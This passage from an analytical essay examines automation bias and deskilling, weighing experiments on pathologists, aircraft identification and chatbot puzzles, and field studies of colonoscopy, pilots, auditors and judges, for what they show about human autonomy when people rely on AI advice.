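If this is right, putting a person in the loop is not enough. An operator who approves every target without thinking satisfies the formal requirement, but she has not considered the people she is about to kill any more than the machine has. Jovchevski and colleagues think an error made this way is morally more troubling than the same error by a fully autonomous system with explicit authority to decide, because the army kept the operator there to exercise moral judgement and she did not.

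The dignity argument may rule out too much. An artillery crew that shells a map reference at night does not consider the particular people it kills. If dignity requires attention to each person, much of ordinary warfare violates it too. A defender could say that the commander who ordered the shelling thought about who was likely to be there, but a commander who authorises an autonomous system can also do that.

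Filler reports a consequentialist reply to the dignity argument, one that judges actions mainly by their results. If an algorithm is more discriminating and less cruel than a human, the lives it saves may outweigh any indignity. A villager living near a military depot might well prefer a machine to a thoughtful officer if the machine were half as likely to kill her by mistake, and it is hard to see how ignoring her choice would respect her dignity. The reply is less convincing for the enemy soldier, who is the intended target in either case. Filler himself still regards the intuition behind the dignity argument as central to the ethics of war.

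### Opaque people and the cost of refusing

Filler insists that people must keep responsibility for killing, but he does not think opacity sets AI systems apart, because fear, memory and time pressure make human decisions opaque too. An AI system may even leave a better record of the information it used and the options it ruled out. But such a record does not supply the justification that Jovchevski and colleagues ask for. If an officer approved a strike without forming any view of it, the record can show only the system's grounds for the strike.

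Refusing to use a machine can also lead to deaths. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a slower or less discriminating human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is not blameless, because she accepts harm she could have foreseen and avoided. How far this applies depends on whether she knows the system is more precise where she plans to use it. Filler gives the example of an algorithm trained in cities to flag certain behaviour as hostile, when the same behaviour may be ordinary for civilians in the countryside. He accepts that a simpler system may be ethically preferable to an advanced one whose behaviour nobody can predict.

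A commander can usually use the better system and still exercise judgement. For example, she could rely on it to identify a vehicle and then decide for herself whether destroying the vehicle is worth the risk to people nearby. The two aims conflict only when her judgement makes the results worse, as it did for the doctor who wrongly trusted her own confidence and was right about 86 patients instead of 90. Jovchevski and colleagues allow deference to a system that far outperforms people who cannot check it. If they apply this to killing, they must either give up the duty in such cases or accept that some people will die because of it.

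Exercising judgement in advance reduces the conflict. Suppose a ship's captain has a defence system that must fire at incoming missiles within seconds. She cannot assess each target, but she can decide beforehand that the system may fire only at very fast objects, and never near a civilian air route. If the system kills someone by mistake, she can tell his family why she chose those limits and what she did to protect people like him, though not why the system fired at him.

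In practice, a deferential operator may also be worse than an openly autonomous system. A captain who knows that nobody will review the targets has to set strict limits. If she believes that an operator will catch mistakes, she may set looser limits, and if the operator then approves every target, neither of them will have judged whether the system should fire.

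## What controlled experiments show about following machine advice

Judging whether someone was wrong to follow a machine requires knowing the right answer and what evidence the person had for it. Experimenters can control both. They decide when the machine will be wrong, give participants some way to notice the error, and count how many follow the machine anyway. Some experimenters also record each participant's answer before showing them the machine's.

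In 1992, in one of the first such experiments, Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots in a flight simulator. Of the pilots whose automated checklist pointed to the wrong engine, 75 percent shut that engine down, compared with 25 percent of those with a traditional checklist. This suggests that the automated advice accounted for about two-thirds of the mistakes in the first group.

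In 2000 Linda Skitka's group distinguished errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. Most recent experiments test only errors of commission, by giving people a wrong recommendation. They provide little evidence about omissions, such as when a doctor never opens a patient's chart because the software ranked the patient low.

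In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 percent and 46 percent. Part of each gap reflects the benefit of good advice, not the harm of bad advice. Measuring how often machine advice leads people to abandon right answers requires knowing what they would have answered alone.

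### Pathologists who estimated twice

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, this time with an AI system's figure on the screen. The figures came from a real system and included its actual mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the true figure, because one method of DNA sequencing needs at least that share of tumour cells.

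In 560 assisted estimates, participants switched to the AI's side of the decision threshold 67 times, wrongly in 38 cases and rightly in 29. The AI still brought estimates closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Both results can hold because even a small change can alter the decision if it crosses the threshold, but a larger one that stays on the same side does not. If the true figure is 27 percent, moving from 28 to 24 could change which test a patient gets, while moving from 80 to 70 would not.

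Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 percent, because participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 estimates. In most of the 560, participants could not have made this error, because the AI was right or their own first answer was already wrong. The rate among the cases where they could have made it would be 19 percent if there were 200 such cases, and 38 percent if there were only 100.

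The two-week gap makes the switches harder to interpret. Pathologists often disagree about this kind of estimate, and one pathologist may give a different estimate when she sees the same image again. Nobody in the experiment made both estimates without the AI, so some of the 67 switches, right and wrong, may have been ordinary inconsistency. A participant may also have forgotten her first estimate. Strong automation bias requires her to knowingly give up her own judgement for the machine's, and she did not do that if she had forgotten it.

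*Stuck on Suggestions*, a further analysis of the same data, finds that the AI's figure influenced the assisted estimates almost as much as the participants' own first estimates did. It attributes this to *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. But it also notes that moving about halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational, and that people usually move only about 30 percent of the way. A pathologist who moves halfway may be anchored, or she may be treating the AI like a competent colleague. Participants who were more experienced, or more confident in their first estimates, relied on the AI less. People who weigh advice against their own ability would be expected to do this, though experience could also protect people from anchoring.

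### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

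Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Since random advice contradicts a person's first answer about half the time, they probably gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. Most of them were bad at the task. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they got an average of 2.65 right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who does little better than chance has good reason to switch when told that a well-tested system disagrees, and participants could not have known that the advice was random. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round right switched 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who had got every round wrong.

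Horowitz and Kahn focused on people's knowledge of AI. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that people with the least background in AI would switch their answers on its advice 20 percent of the time. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. They conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. However, they counted all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean that people relied on AI too much.

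In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide. The members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of those trials.

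The cadets changed their answers only about 60 percent as often as the public did. (The paper's tables and text give different rates, but the ratio is similar in both.) Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets needed less advice because they were better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public. The cadets also took part in 2025, three years after the public, so they had had more chance to use AI tools.

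The cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when they described it as still in training. The public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. The cadets' trust therefore responded to the little evidence they had. This matters for autonomy because one argument that deference undermines it is that people's trust may not respond to evidence.

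Whether the adviser was a machine mattered less. Cadets switched 6.5 percent of the time on an AI's advice and 6.1 percent on a human analyst's, and the gap among the matched public was also small. In the full sample of 9,000, a well-tested human persuaded people more often than a well-tested AI did. Much of the apparent deference to machines in these experiments may therefore be deference to advice of any kind.

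In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) tested people who had reason to resist an AI's advice, because their decisions involved real money and affected others. They conclude that people relied on the advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment, often to the detriment of third parties.

This is some of the best experimental evidence for strong automation bias, but the reply about the radiologist who updates his view of a nodule after seeing the system's label could also be made here. If someone expects a business partner to cheat her, and an AI's recommendation to trust him leads her to infer that he is probably honest, she has changed her mind about him. She would be acting against her judgement only if she followed the advice while still expecting him to cheat.

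### Wrong answers from a chatbot

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what they call *cognitive surrender*: adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides one's own intuition and deliberation. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it must cost 5 cents, because a 10-cent ball would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

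In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. Participants who had the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93 percent of the time and its wrong answers 80 percent of the time.

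| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 46% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 32% |

The 80 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Shaw and Nave did not record what participants thought before they consulted it, and its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. The fall in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of its influence. Participants consulted the chatbot on 53 percent of the puzzles it got wrong. If having it available affected only the people who consulted it, the 14-point fall means about 27 in every 100 consultations led someone to give a wrong answer who would otherwise have been right. Most of the other people who followed it would probably have been wrong anyway.

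The participants also did better overall with the chatbot, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They solved an average of 51 percent across the two kinds of puzzle, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. A person who cared only about her score would have been right to use it, but she would have done better still by checking its answers, which took only a little arithmetic.

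People with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it. Their better results justify some of this increase, but their accuracy was only 5 points higher. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after each puzzle, people were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This supports the argument about missing failure signals, since people who are equally sure in both cases can't rely on a feeling of doubt to decide when to check.

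Shaw and Nave's data also give some support to both explanations of automation bias, overtrust and the mental shortcut. In the first experiment, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, as the overtrust explanation predicts. Across all three experiments, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less affected by whether the chatbot was right, which fits the shortcut explanation that people follow machines to save effort.

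"Surrender" describes a state of mind, which Shaw and Nave did not observe directly. They counted a participant as surrendering if she consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer. This measure includes someone who worked through the explanation carefully and found it convincing, but it leaves out someone who copied a right answer without reading the explanation, even though she used no more judgement than someone who copied a wrong one.

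The third experiment gives better evidence about whether people were exercising their judgement. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online, paid some of them for each right answer, and told those participants after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent for people who received neither money nor feedback. Many people who follow a wrong answer are evidently able to reject it but don't use their judgement until they have more reason to, as in weak automation bias. The experiment did not test payment and feedback separately, so part of the improvement may have come from learning that the chatbot made mistakes. Even with both, people followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often than they rejected them.

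### Time pressure

Participants in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment did not switch to wrong advice more often under time pressure. Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown, and participants made 19 wrong switches with it and 19 without it. The wrong switches were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases, that difference could be chance. The evidence was clearer that people under time pressure generally moved closer to the AI's figure, whether it was right or wrong.

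Shaw and Nave's second experiment had 485 participants, some of whom had 30 seconds for each puzzle. People with the time limit followed 72 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 75 percent for people without it. But among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, the limit lowered accuracy on the puzzles the chatbot got wrong from 20 percent to 12 percent. When all three experiments were pooled, people under time pressure were more likely to reject a wrong answer and then fail to find the right one, partly because Shaw and Nave counted running out of time as an error.

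These results suggest that time pressure reduces people's ability to replace a wrong recommendation more than their willingness to doubt it. An officer with 36 seconds to review each strike may sense that something is wrong with one but not have time to work out what to do instead.

The difficulty of a decision may affect reliance more than time pressure does. *Measuring the effect of mental workload and explanations on appropriate AI reliance* reports that participants relied on AI appropriately when decisions demanded little mental effort, but relied on it too much when decisions demanded a lot. If the same is true of professionals, they will be worst at supervising a machine in the hard cases, where their employers most want human oversight.

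### Why the rates differ so much

Critics of automation could cite the 80 percent from the chatbot experiment, while its defenders could cite the 7 percent from the pathologists. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) warns that the field has several inconsistent definitions and measures, a problem these experiments illustrate.

| Experiment | What the percentage counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pathologists | Right estimates changed to wrong ones, out of all assisted estimates | 7% |
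| Aircraft, matched public | Wrong AI advice followed, out of the easier trials | 9% |
| Chatbot, first experiment | Wrong answers adopted, out of consultations where the chatbot was wrong | 80% |

The first and last figures are much closer than they look. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 points when it was wrong, and it was wrong about half the time. People therefore lost a right answer on about 7 percent of all the puzzles on which they could use it, which matches the pathologists' rate. The match is partly a coincidence, because the systems made errors at different rates and the chatbot figure is a net loss. But it shows that most people who consult a machine on a case it gets wrong can follow its advice, even though its errors change only a small share of all their decisions for the worse.

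*Stuck on Suggestions* cites reviews of earlier medical experiments that found rates of 6 to 11 percent on the pathologists' measure. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26 percent. At a rate of 7 percent, a hospital's doctors making 10,000 assisted decisions a year would abandon about 700 right answers, though they might also correct more mistakes than that.

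### People who reject good advice

Other experiments have found people doing the opposite. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published the best-known evidence of algorithm aversion in 2015. Their participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen some of its errors, were less likely to choose it. This was true even of people who had seen it outperform the human forecaster, though choosing the human lowered their expected pay.

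Shaw and Nave note that people in other studies often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's. One way to reconcile these findings is that people start with a favourable view of machines and lose it quickly when they see one fail. Most of Shaw and Nave's participants never found out that the chatbot was misleading them. Those who received payment and feedback did find out, but they still followed 92 percent of its right answers, slightly more than the people who received neither, and rejected many more of its wrong ones.

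This is probably because they could check the answers. A person can test the answer to a puzzle but cannot test a forecast until the event happens. Someone who has seen a forecasting model fail can only decide how much to trust it in general, and may overreact. Recommendations from decision-support tools can resemble either case. A doctor can immediately compare a sepsis alert with the patient's chart, but a judge who doubts a risk score may wait years to learn whether the prisoner reoffends.

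People also ignore machines without having seen them fail. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and the time limit hurt them about as much as it would have without the chatbot. Rosbach and colleagues found that the pathologists were mostly unwilling to accept advice that contradicted their first estimates, whether it was right or wrong, and suggested that automation bias may not be the main bias in such work. According to *AI assistance in peer feedback provision*, students acted on only 9 percent of the AI suggestions they received about their comments on one another's work. Less accurate suggestions were more likely to prompt a revision, possibly because they seemed to need correcting.

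Rejecting good advice is an error, but it isn't always a failure of autonomy. Some of the pathologists who kept a wrong estimate may have looked again and decided that the AI was mistaken. Others may have dismissed its advice out of pride, which ignores the evidence just as automatic agreement does. An experimenter who records only the pathologists' answers cannot tell which of them reconsidered.

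### Whether the deference was unreasonable

The aircraft experiments show how hard it is to say that people were wrong to defer to the machine. Every participant could see the contrary evidence in the easier rounds, but most members of the public lacked the expertise that Jovchevski and colleagues require to call someone biased. By that standard, many of the trials that Kahn and colleagues coded as automation bias might only show non-experts taking advice.

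The chatbot experiments are different, because most adults can check that $1.10 plus 10 cents is too much. But participants had good reason to expect the chatbot to be right, since people who use chatbots know that they usually handle short sums well. The researchers had made this one far less reliable without telling anyone. Copying its answer was reasonable given the evidence participants had, although they could have improved their odds of being right with a few seconds' work. Shaw and Nave themselves say that cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational.

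When the machine is wrong half the time, researchers need far fewer participants to observe enough errors. But such experiments may understate how readily people follow a system that has been right for months. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

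Other features of these experiments could exaggerate the problem. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) suggest that a long series of similar tasks may make participants complacent. Rosbach and colleagues gave their unpaid volunteers no clinical background on the patients, and they suspect that some worked less diligently than they would in practice. The pathologists reviewed 20 images at home, knowing that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

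Experimenters could learn more about autonomy by applying John Christman's test and asking participants to reflect on how they made their decisions. Shaw and Nave debriefed participants at the end of each session, and could also have shown each one her answers and asked whether she was content with how she had relied on the chatbot. A participant who said she trusted it with sums and preferred to spend her time on other things would be in a very different position from one who was shocked at how little she had thought, even though their scores would be the same.

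### Whether people lose the ability to decide alone

An hour-long experiment cannot show that people lose a skill over years. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their experiment covered only one set of encounters with the chatbot, and that trust may grow or fade with experience. Researchers can study a loss of skill much more easily if they follow people for longer and then take the machine away.

*Impact of AI assistance on student agency* (Darvishi, Khosravi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,625 students in ten courses who reviewed one another's work. For four weeks, an AI system prompted all of them to improve comments that were too vague or too short. For the next four weeks, the researchers kept the prompts for some students and removed them for others. Some of those who lost the prompts received a checklist for monitoring their own work. The students who lost the prompts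 struggled to keep up the quality of their feedback. The checklists helped, but less than the AI prompts did. The researchers conclude that students tended to rely on the prompts instead of learning from them.

This doesn't show that the prompts made anyone worse. All of the students had them during the first four weeks, so no group practised without AI throughout. Suppose a student's feedback would have scored 60 out of 100 before the course, and that it scored 75 with the prompts and 60 after they stopped. She hasn't improved, but she hasn't lost any skill. If unaided practice would have raised her score to 70 by then, the prompts have left her 10 points below where she would otherwise have been, which would also count as deskilling. The drop from 75 to 60 doesn't show what unaided practice would have achieved.

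The students' results therefore fit Bainbridge's and Vallor's concern that some people never get enough practice better than they fit the fear that experts will forget what they know. To test that fear, researchers would have to measure experts' unaided skill, assign some at random to work with a machine for months, and then test everyone without it. Employers and patients might reasonably object, because the experiment would either withhold a useful system from some staff or let the skills of the others decline.

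## What studies of people at work show

Four Polish clinics came close to running that experiment, though for a different purpose. In late 2021 they joined a trial of AI for colonoscopies, in which a doctor inspects a patient's bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided work in roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

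### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The researchers measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas more often tend to prevent more cancers.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards | On | 734 | 25.3% |

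The rate of unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him.

But the mix of patients also changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

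The results with the AI on are another reason for doubt. In randomised trials, AI of this kind raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. If nothing but the doctors' unaided work had changed, detection with the AI should have been well above 28 percent, but it was 25 percent. Something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Or the doctors may have been searching so much less carefully that the AI did not make up for it.

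The fall was also uneven. The five women's detection rate dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the fourteen men's went from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Detection fell most at the clinics that started with the highest rates. Unusually high rates tend to fall back toward the average, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, so some of this decline might have happened without any AI.

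Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Three months is a short time in which to lose a skill built over 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when such a system was on. A doctor who has come to expect a marker around each polyp may search less actively when no markers will appear. In Feinberg's terms, she would still have the capacity to find polyps but would not fully exercise it.

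In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call *skill reallocation*. Doctors who can count on a machine to spot polyps may put more effort into exposing the whole bowel wall, or into telling dangerous growths from harmless ones. This would change how they work without making them worse doctors. Nobody measured whether the Polish doctors did this. If they did, it did not bring detection on AI days back to its earlier level. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

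### Whether the loss lasts

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3 percent of colonoscopies in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. Neither group's change from the first phase to the last was statistically significant.

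Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that any deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Such a recovery would fit a lapse of attention better than a lost ability.

However, the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, which would make them unlikely to lose skill because of it. The study was also too small to rule out a loss. Within the margin of error, this group's rate could have fallen to about 23 percent or risen to about 31 percent, and a fall to 23 percent would be nearly as large as the Polish one.

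The result for the less experienced doctors is hard to interpret for a different reason. Their first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and doctors at that stage of their careers might be expected to improve in that time. Without a comparison group that trained for the same period with no AI, it is impossible to tell whether the AI slowed their learning. The experiment on students who lost their AI prompts had the same problem. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies, so these doctors might not have improved much even without AI.

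*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Okumura and colleagues, covers three years at a single Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. As in the Polish study, doctors worked both with and without the AI during the same period, but here their unaided detection did not decline. Those who had started with high detection rates improved. This counts against the idea that working with AI part of the time is enough to make doctors careless without it. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, finds it reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Improvement from practice over the three years could also have hidden a small harmful effect.

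The evidence that AI makes experienced doctors worse at colonoscopy rests mostly on one study with serious confounders. Its figures still show how hard it can be for doctors to judge whether to rely on AI. A doctor who compared her Polish clinic's results on days with and without the AI would conclude that it raised adenoma detection from 22.4 to 25.3 percent, and might reasonably decide to rely on it. Her comparison would leave out the period before the clinics introduced the AI, when they found adenomas in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in the same way, because the doctors in them may do worse than usual without it.

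A doctor who always has the AI may detect adenomas almost as well even if she searches less carefully. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which the AI increased adenoma detection whatever the doctor's skill. But according to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the benefits are smaller or inconsistent for sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. When the AI fails to mark one of these, only the doctor's own search can find it. Losing the skill to search therefore reduces her autonomy, because she needs it to check the machine.

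### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours each on average. The researchers switched automatic systems on and off in a simulator and measured how well the pilots flew, but relied on the pilots' own reports of how much they practised. Only two said they ever flew with neither the autopilot nor the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. None reported practising navigation by radio beacons without the flight computer.

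The pilots had mostly kept their manual flying skills. While approaching the airport area, they strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes when flying by hand from basic instruments, and from 1 of 48 with the autopilot on. The difference was not statistically significant, but a test of 16 people could easily miss a moderate decline.

Some of the worst results came when pilots used only part of the automation. After breaking off a landing, they missed their assigned speed 12 times out of 32 when they steered by hand and an automatic throttle set the engine power. They missed it twice when they controlled both themselves. Casner and colleagues had seen similar errors earlier in the flight, and suspected a problem with the automatic throttle, or with pilots' understanding of it, when it ran without the autopilot. If the pilots did misunderstand it, they were unable to predict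 what the machine would do, rather than having forgotten how to fly.

The pilots had more trouble with tasks that required thinking. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed from the assigned altitude in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew by hand along the computer's route, their altitude errors averaged 732 feet. Pilots who miss by more than 4,000 feet have probably lost track of the altitude they should be at, rather than failed to hold it. The pilots also had more frequent and serious problems recognising instrument failures, which the researchers caused after secretly disabling the system that warns of them.

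Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build and update a picture of where they are, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". This ability matters more for autonomy than manual flying skill. A pilot who can hold any altitude without knowing which one to hold can still carry out the computer's plan, but would struggle to judge it.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7 percent when flying by hand from basic instruments. Their performance on the thinking tasks was associated with how often their minds wandered while using the automation. The researchers conclude that pilots may keep these skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing.

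That would partly answer Vallor's doubt about whether supervising a machine is enough practice, since it might be enough for people who keep working out for themselves what the machine should do next. But cause and effect could also be reversed, because a pilot who finds navigation difficult may be quicker to stop following it.

Nobody had tested these 16 pilots before they began to use automation, so the study cannot directly show that they got worse. But all of them said they had once received considerable training in navigating by beacons, which makes a decline likely. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still controlled the aircraft well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues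 found a similar pattern in pilots who had never stopped flying, as one would expect if watching a computer navigate is poor practice at navigating.

### What auditors and financial staff report

Research on office work relies more on self-reports. Buijsman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wessel of financial professionals who used decision-support systems. As the professionals relied more on AI, they reported knowing less about their customers, the financial data, and how to do their tasks without AI.

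An adviser who no longer remembers a customer's income can look it up and may judge a loan as well as ever, whereas one who has forgotten how to assess a loan cannot tell whether the system has done it properly. The professionals reported both kinds of loss, but people are unreliable judges of their own skill. Some may only have felt ignorant compared with a system that stored every account. Others may have lost more skill than they realised, because the system worked well enough that they never had to manage without it.

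Self-reports are better evidence about confidence, because people can report fairly well how confident they feel. Buijsman and colleagues, citing a literature survey by Sutton and colleagues, report that doctors who had relied on AI became less confident in their ability to diagnose patients. This finding gives some support to the worry about metacognitive deskilling, and to substantive accounts on which autonomy requires trust in one's own judgement. It does not show that the doctors had become worse at diagnosis, or that their earlier confidence had been justified.

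Buijsman and colleagues also say that auditors who have worked mainly with audit software are less able to perform audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. They cite *A big 4 firm's use of information technology* (Dowling and Leech, 2014), which supports this claim less than they imply. Dowling and Leech interviewed auditors and read internal documents at one large accounting firm to find out how staff reacted to a new system, and their abstract mentions no test of anyone's skill. They report that the system was changing how auditors behaved, partly in ways the firm had not intended, and that audit teams were interacting more often and sooner. Auditors who talk to one another more may well be exercising more judgement.

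The firm had designed the system in response to stricter regulation, and it guided auditors to follow the firm's methods. An auditor might follow them because she has forgotten how to plan an audit herself, because she trusts the system over her own judgement, or because the firm expects her to even when she disagrees. An outsider who saw only her finished audits could not tell which reason applied.

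### Judgement that is costly to act on

The Canadian survey that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, which Gravett described in 2023, is an example of the last possibility. Many of the judges and lawyers surveyed doubted risk scores but preferred to use them for their own protection.

A judge might think a prisoner has only a 10 percent chance of committing another crime, while a risk score labels him dangerous. If she releases him and he reoffends, reporters will ask why she ignored the score. If she keeps him in prison, nobody will find out that he would have been harmless. Following the score can therefore be safer for her, even if she is right that nine in ten such prisoners would not reoffend.

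The judge has examined the case and still believes her own conclusion, so this is not automation bias. With weak bias, she would not have examined the case, and with strong bias, she would have trusted the score over her own judgement. One way to tell bias from pressure would be to ask her in confidence what she thinks of the prisoner. A judge under pressure would give an opinion that differs from the score, while a biased judge would either have no opinion of her own or have given it up.

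The two problems also have different causes, so what helps with one may not help with the other. Showing a biased judge how often the score is wrong could make her trust it less. The judge under pressure already doubts the score, and more evidence of its errors would not protect her from criticism in the newspapers. She needs a court that will defend a reasonable decision even when it turns out badly.

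Doctors who go against NarxCare, the opioid software, can face much more serious consequences, including the loss of their licences and even prosecution. The software's score is based on everything the patient has bought from pharmacies. According to Buijsman and colleagues, who draw on a 2023 paper by Pozzi, this can include painkillers for a pet. Suppose a woman with a broken hip has a high score, and her doctor learns that the earlier prescriptions were for her dog. The doctor now has the signal of failure that users of AI often lack, because she knows why the score is misleading, but acting on that knowledge could still end her career.

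She has lost agency, in Prunkl's sense, but not competence. The judge has lost less agency, because she can still release the prisoner without the same risk to her career. Jain (2024), in *The threat to human autonomy in AI systems is a design problem*, argues that feeling pressured to conform to AI risk assessments limits judges' autonomy. A strictly procedural account might disagree. If the judge has thought about it and wholeheartedly prefers a quiet career to a fair hearing for the prisoner, she is deciding for her own reasons, however poor. If she hates what she is doing, the same account gives more reason to think that her autonomy has suffered.

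The survey cannot show which kind of judge is more common. It also relies on respondents' accounts of their own motives, and they may find it easier to admit using the score to protect themselves than to admit not reading the file. Some who said they doubted the tools may still have given them more weight than they realised. To find out, researchers would need to record each judge's view of a case before she saw the score and compare it with her ruling. The argument about NarxCare shows how incentives might lead a doctor to act against her own judgement, but not how many doctors have done so.

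### Screeners who overrode wrong scores

People at work sometimes resist a machine that is wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child abuse and neglect the county should investigate, with help from a score that predicts the risk to the child. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the screeners' decisions with the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen.

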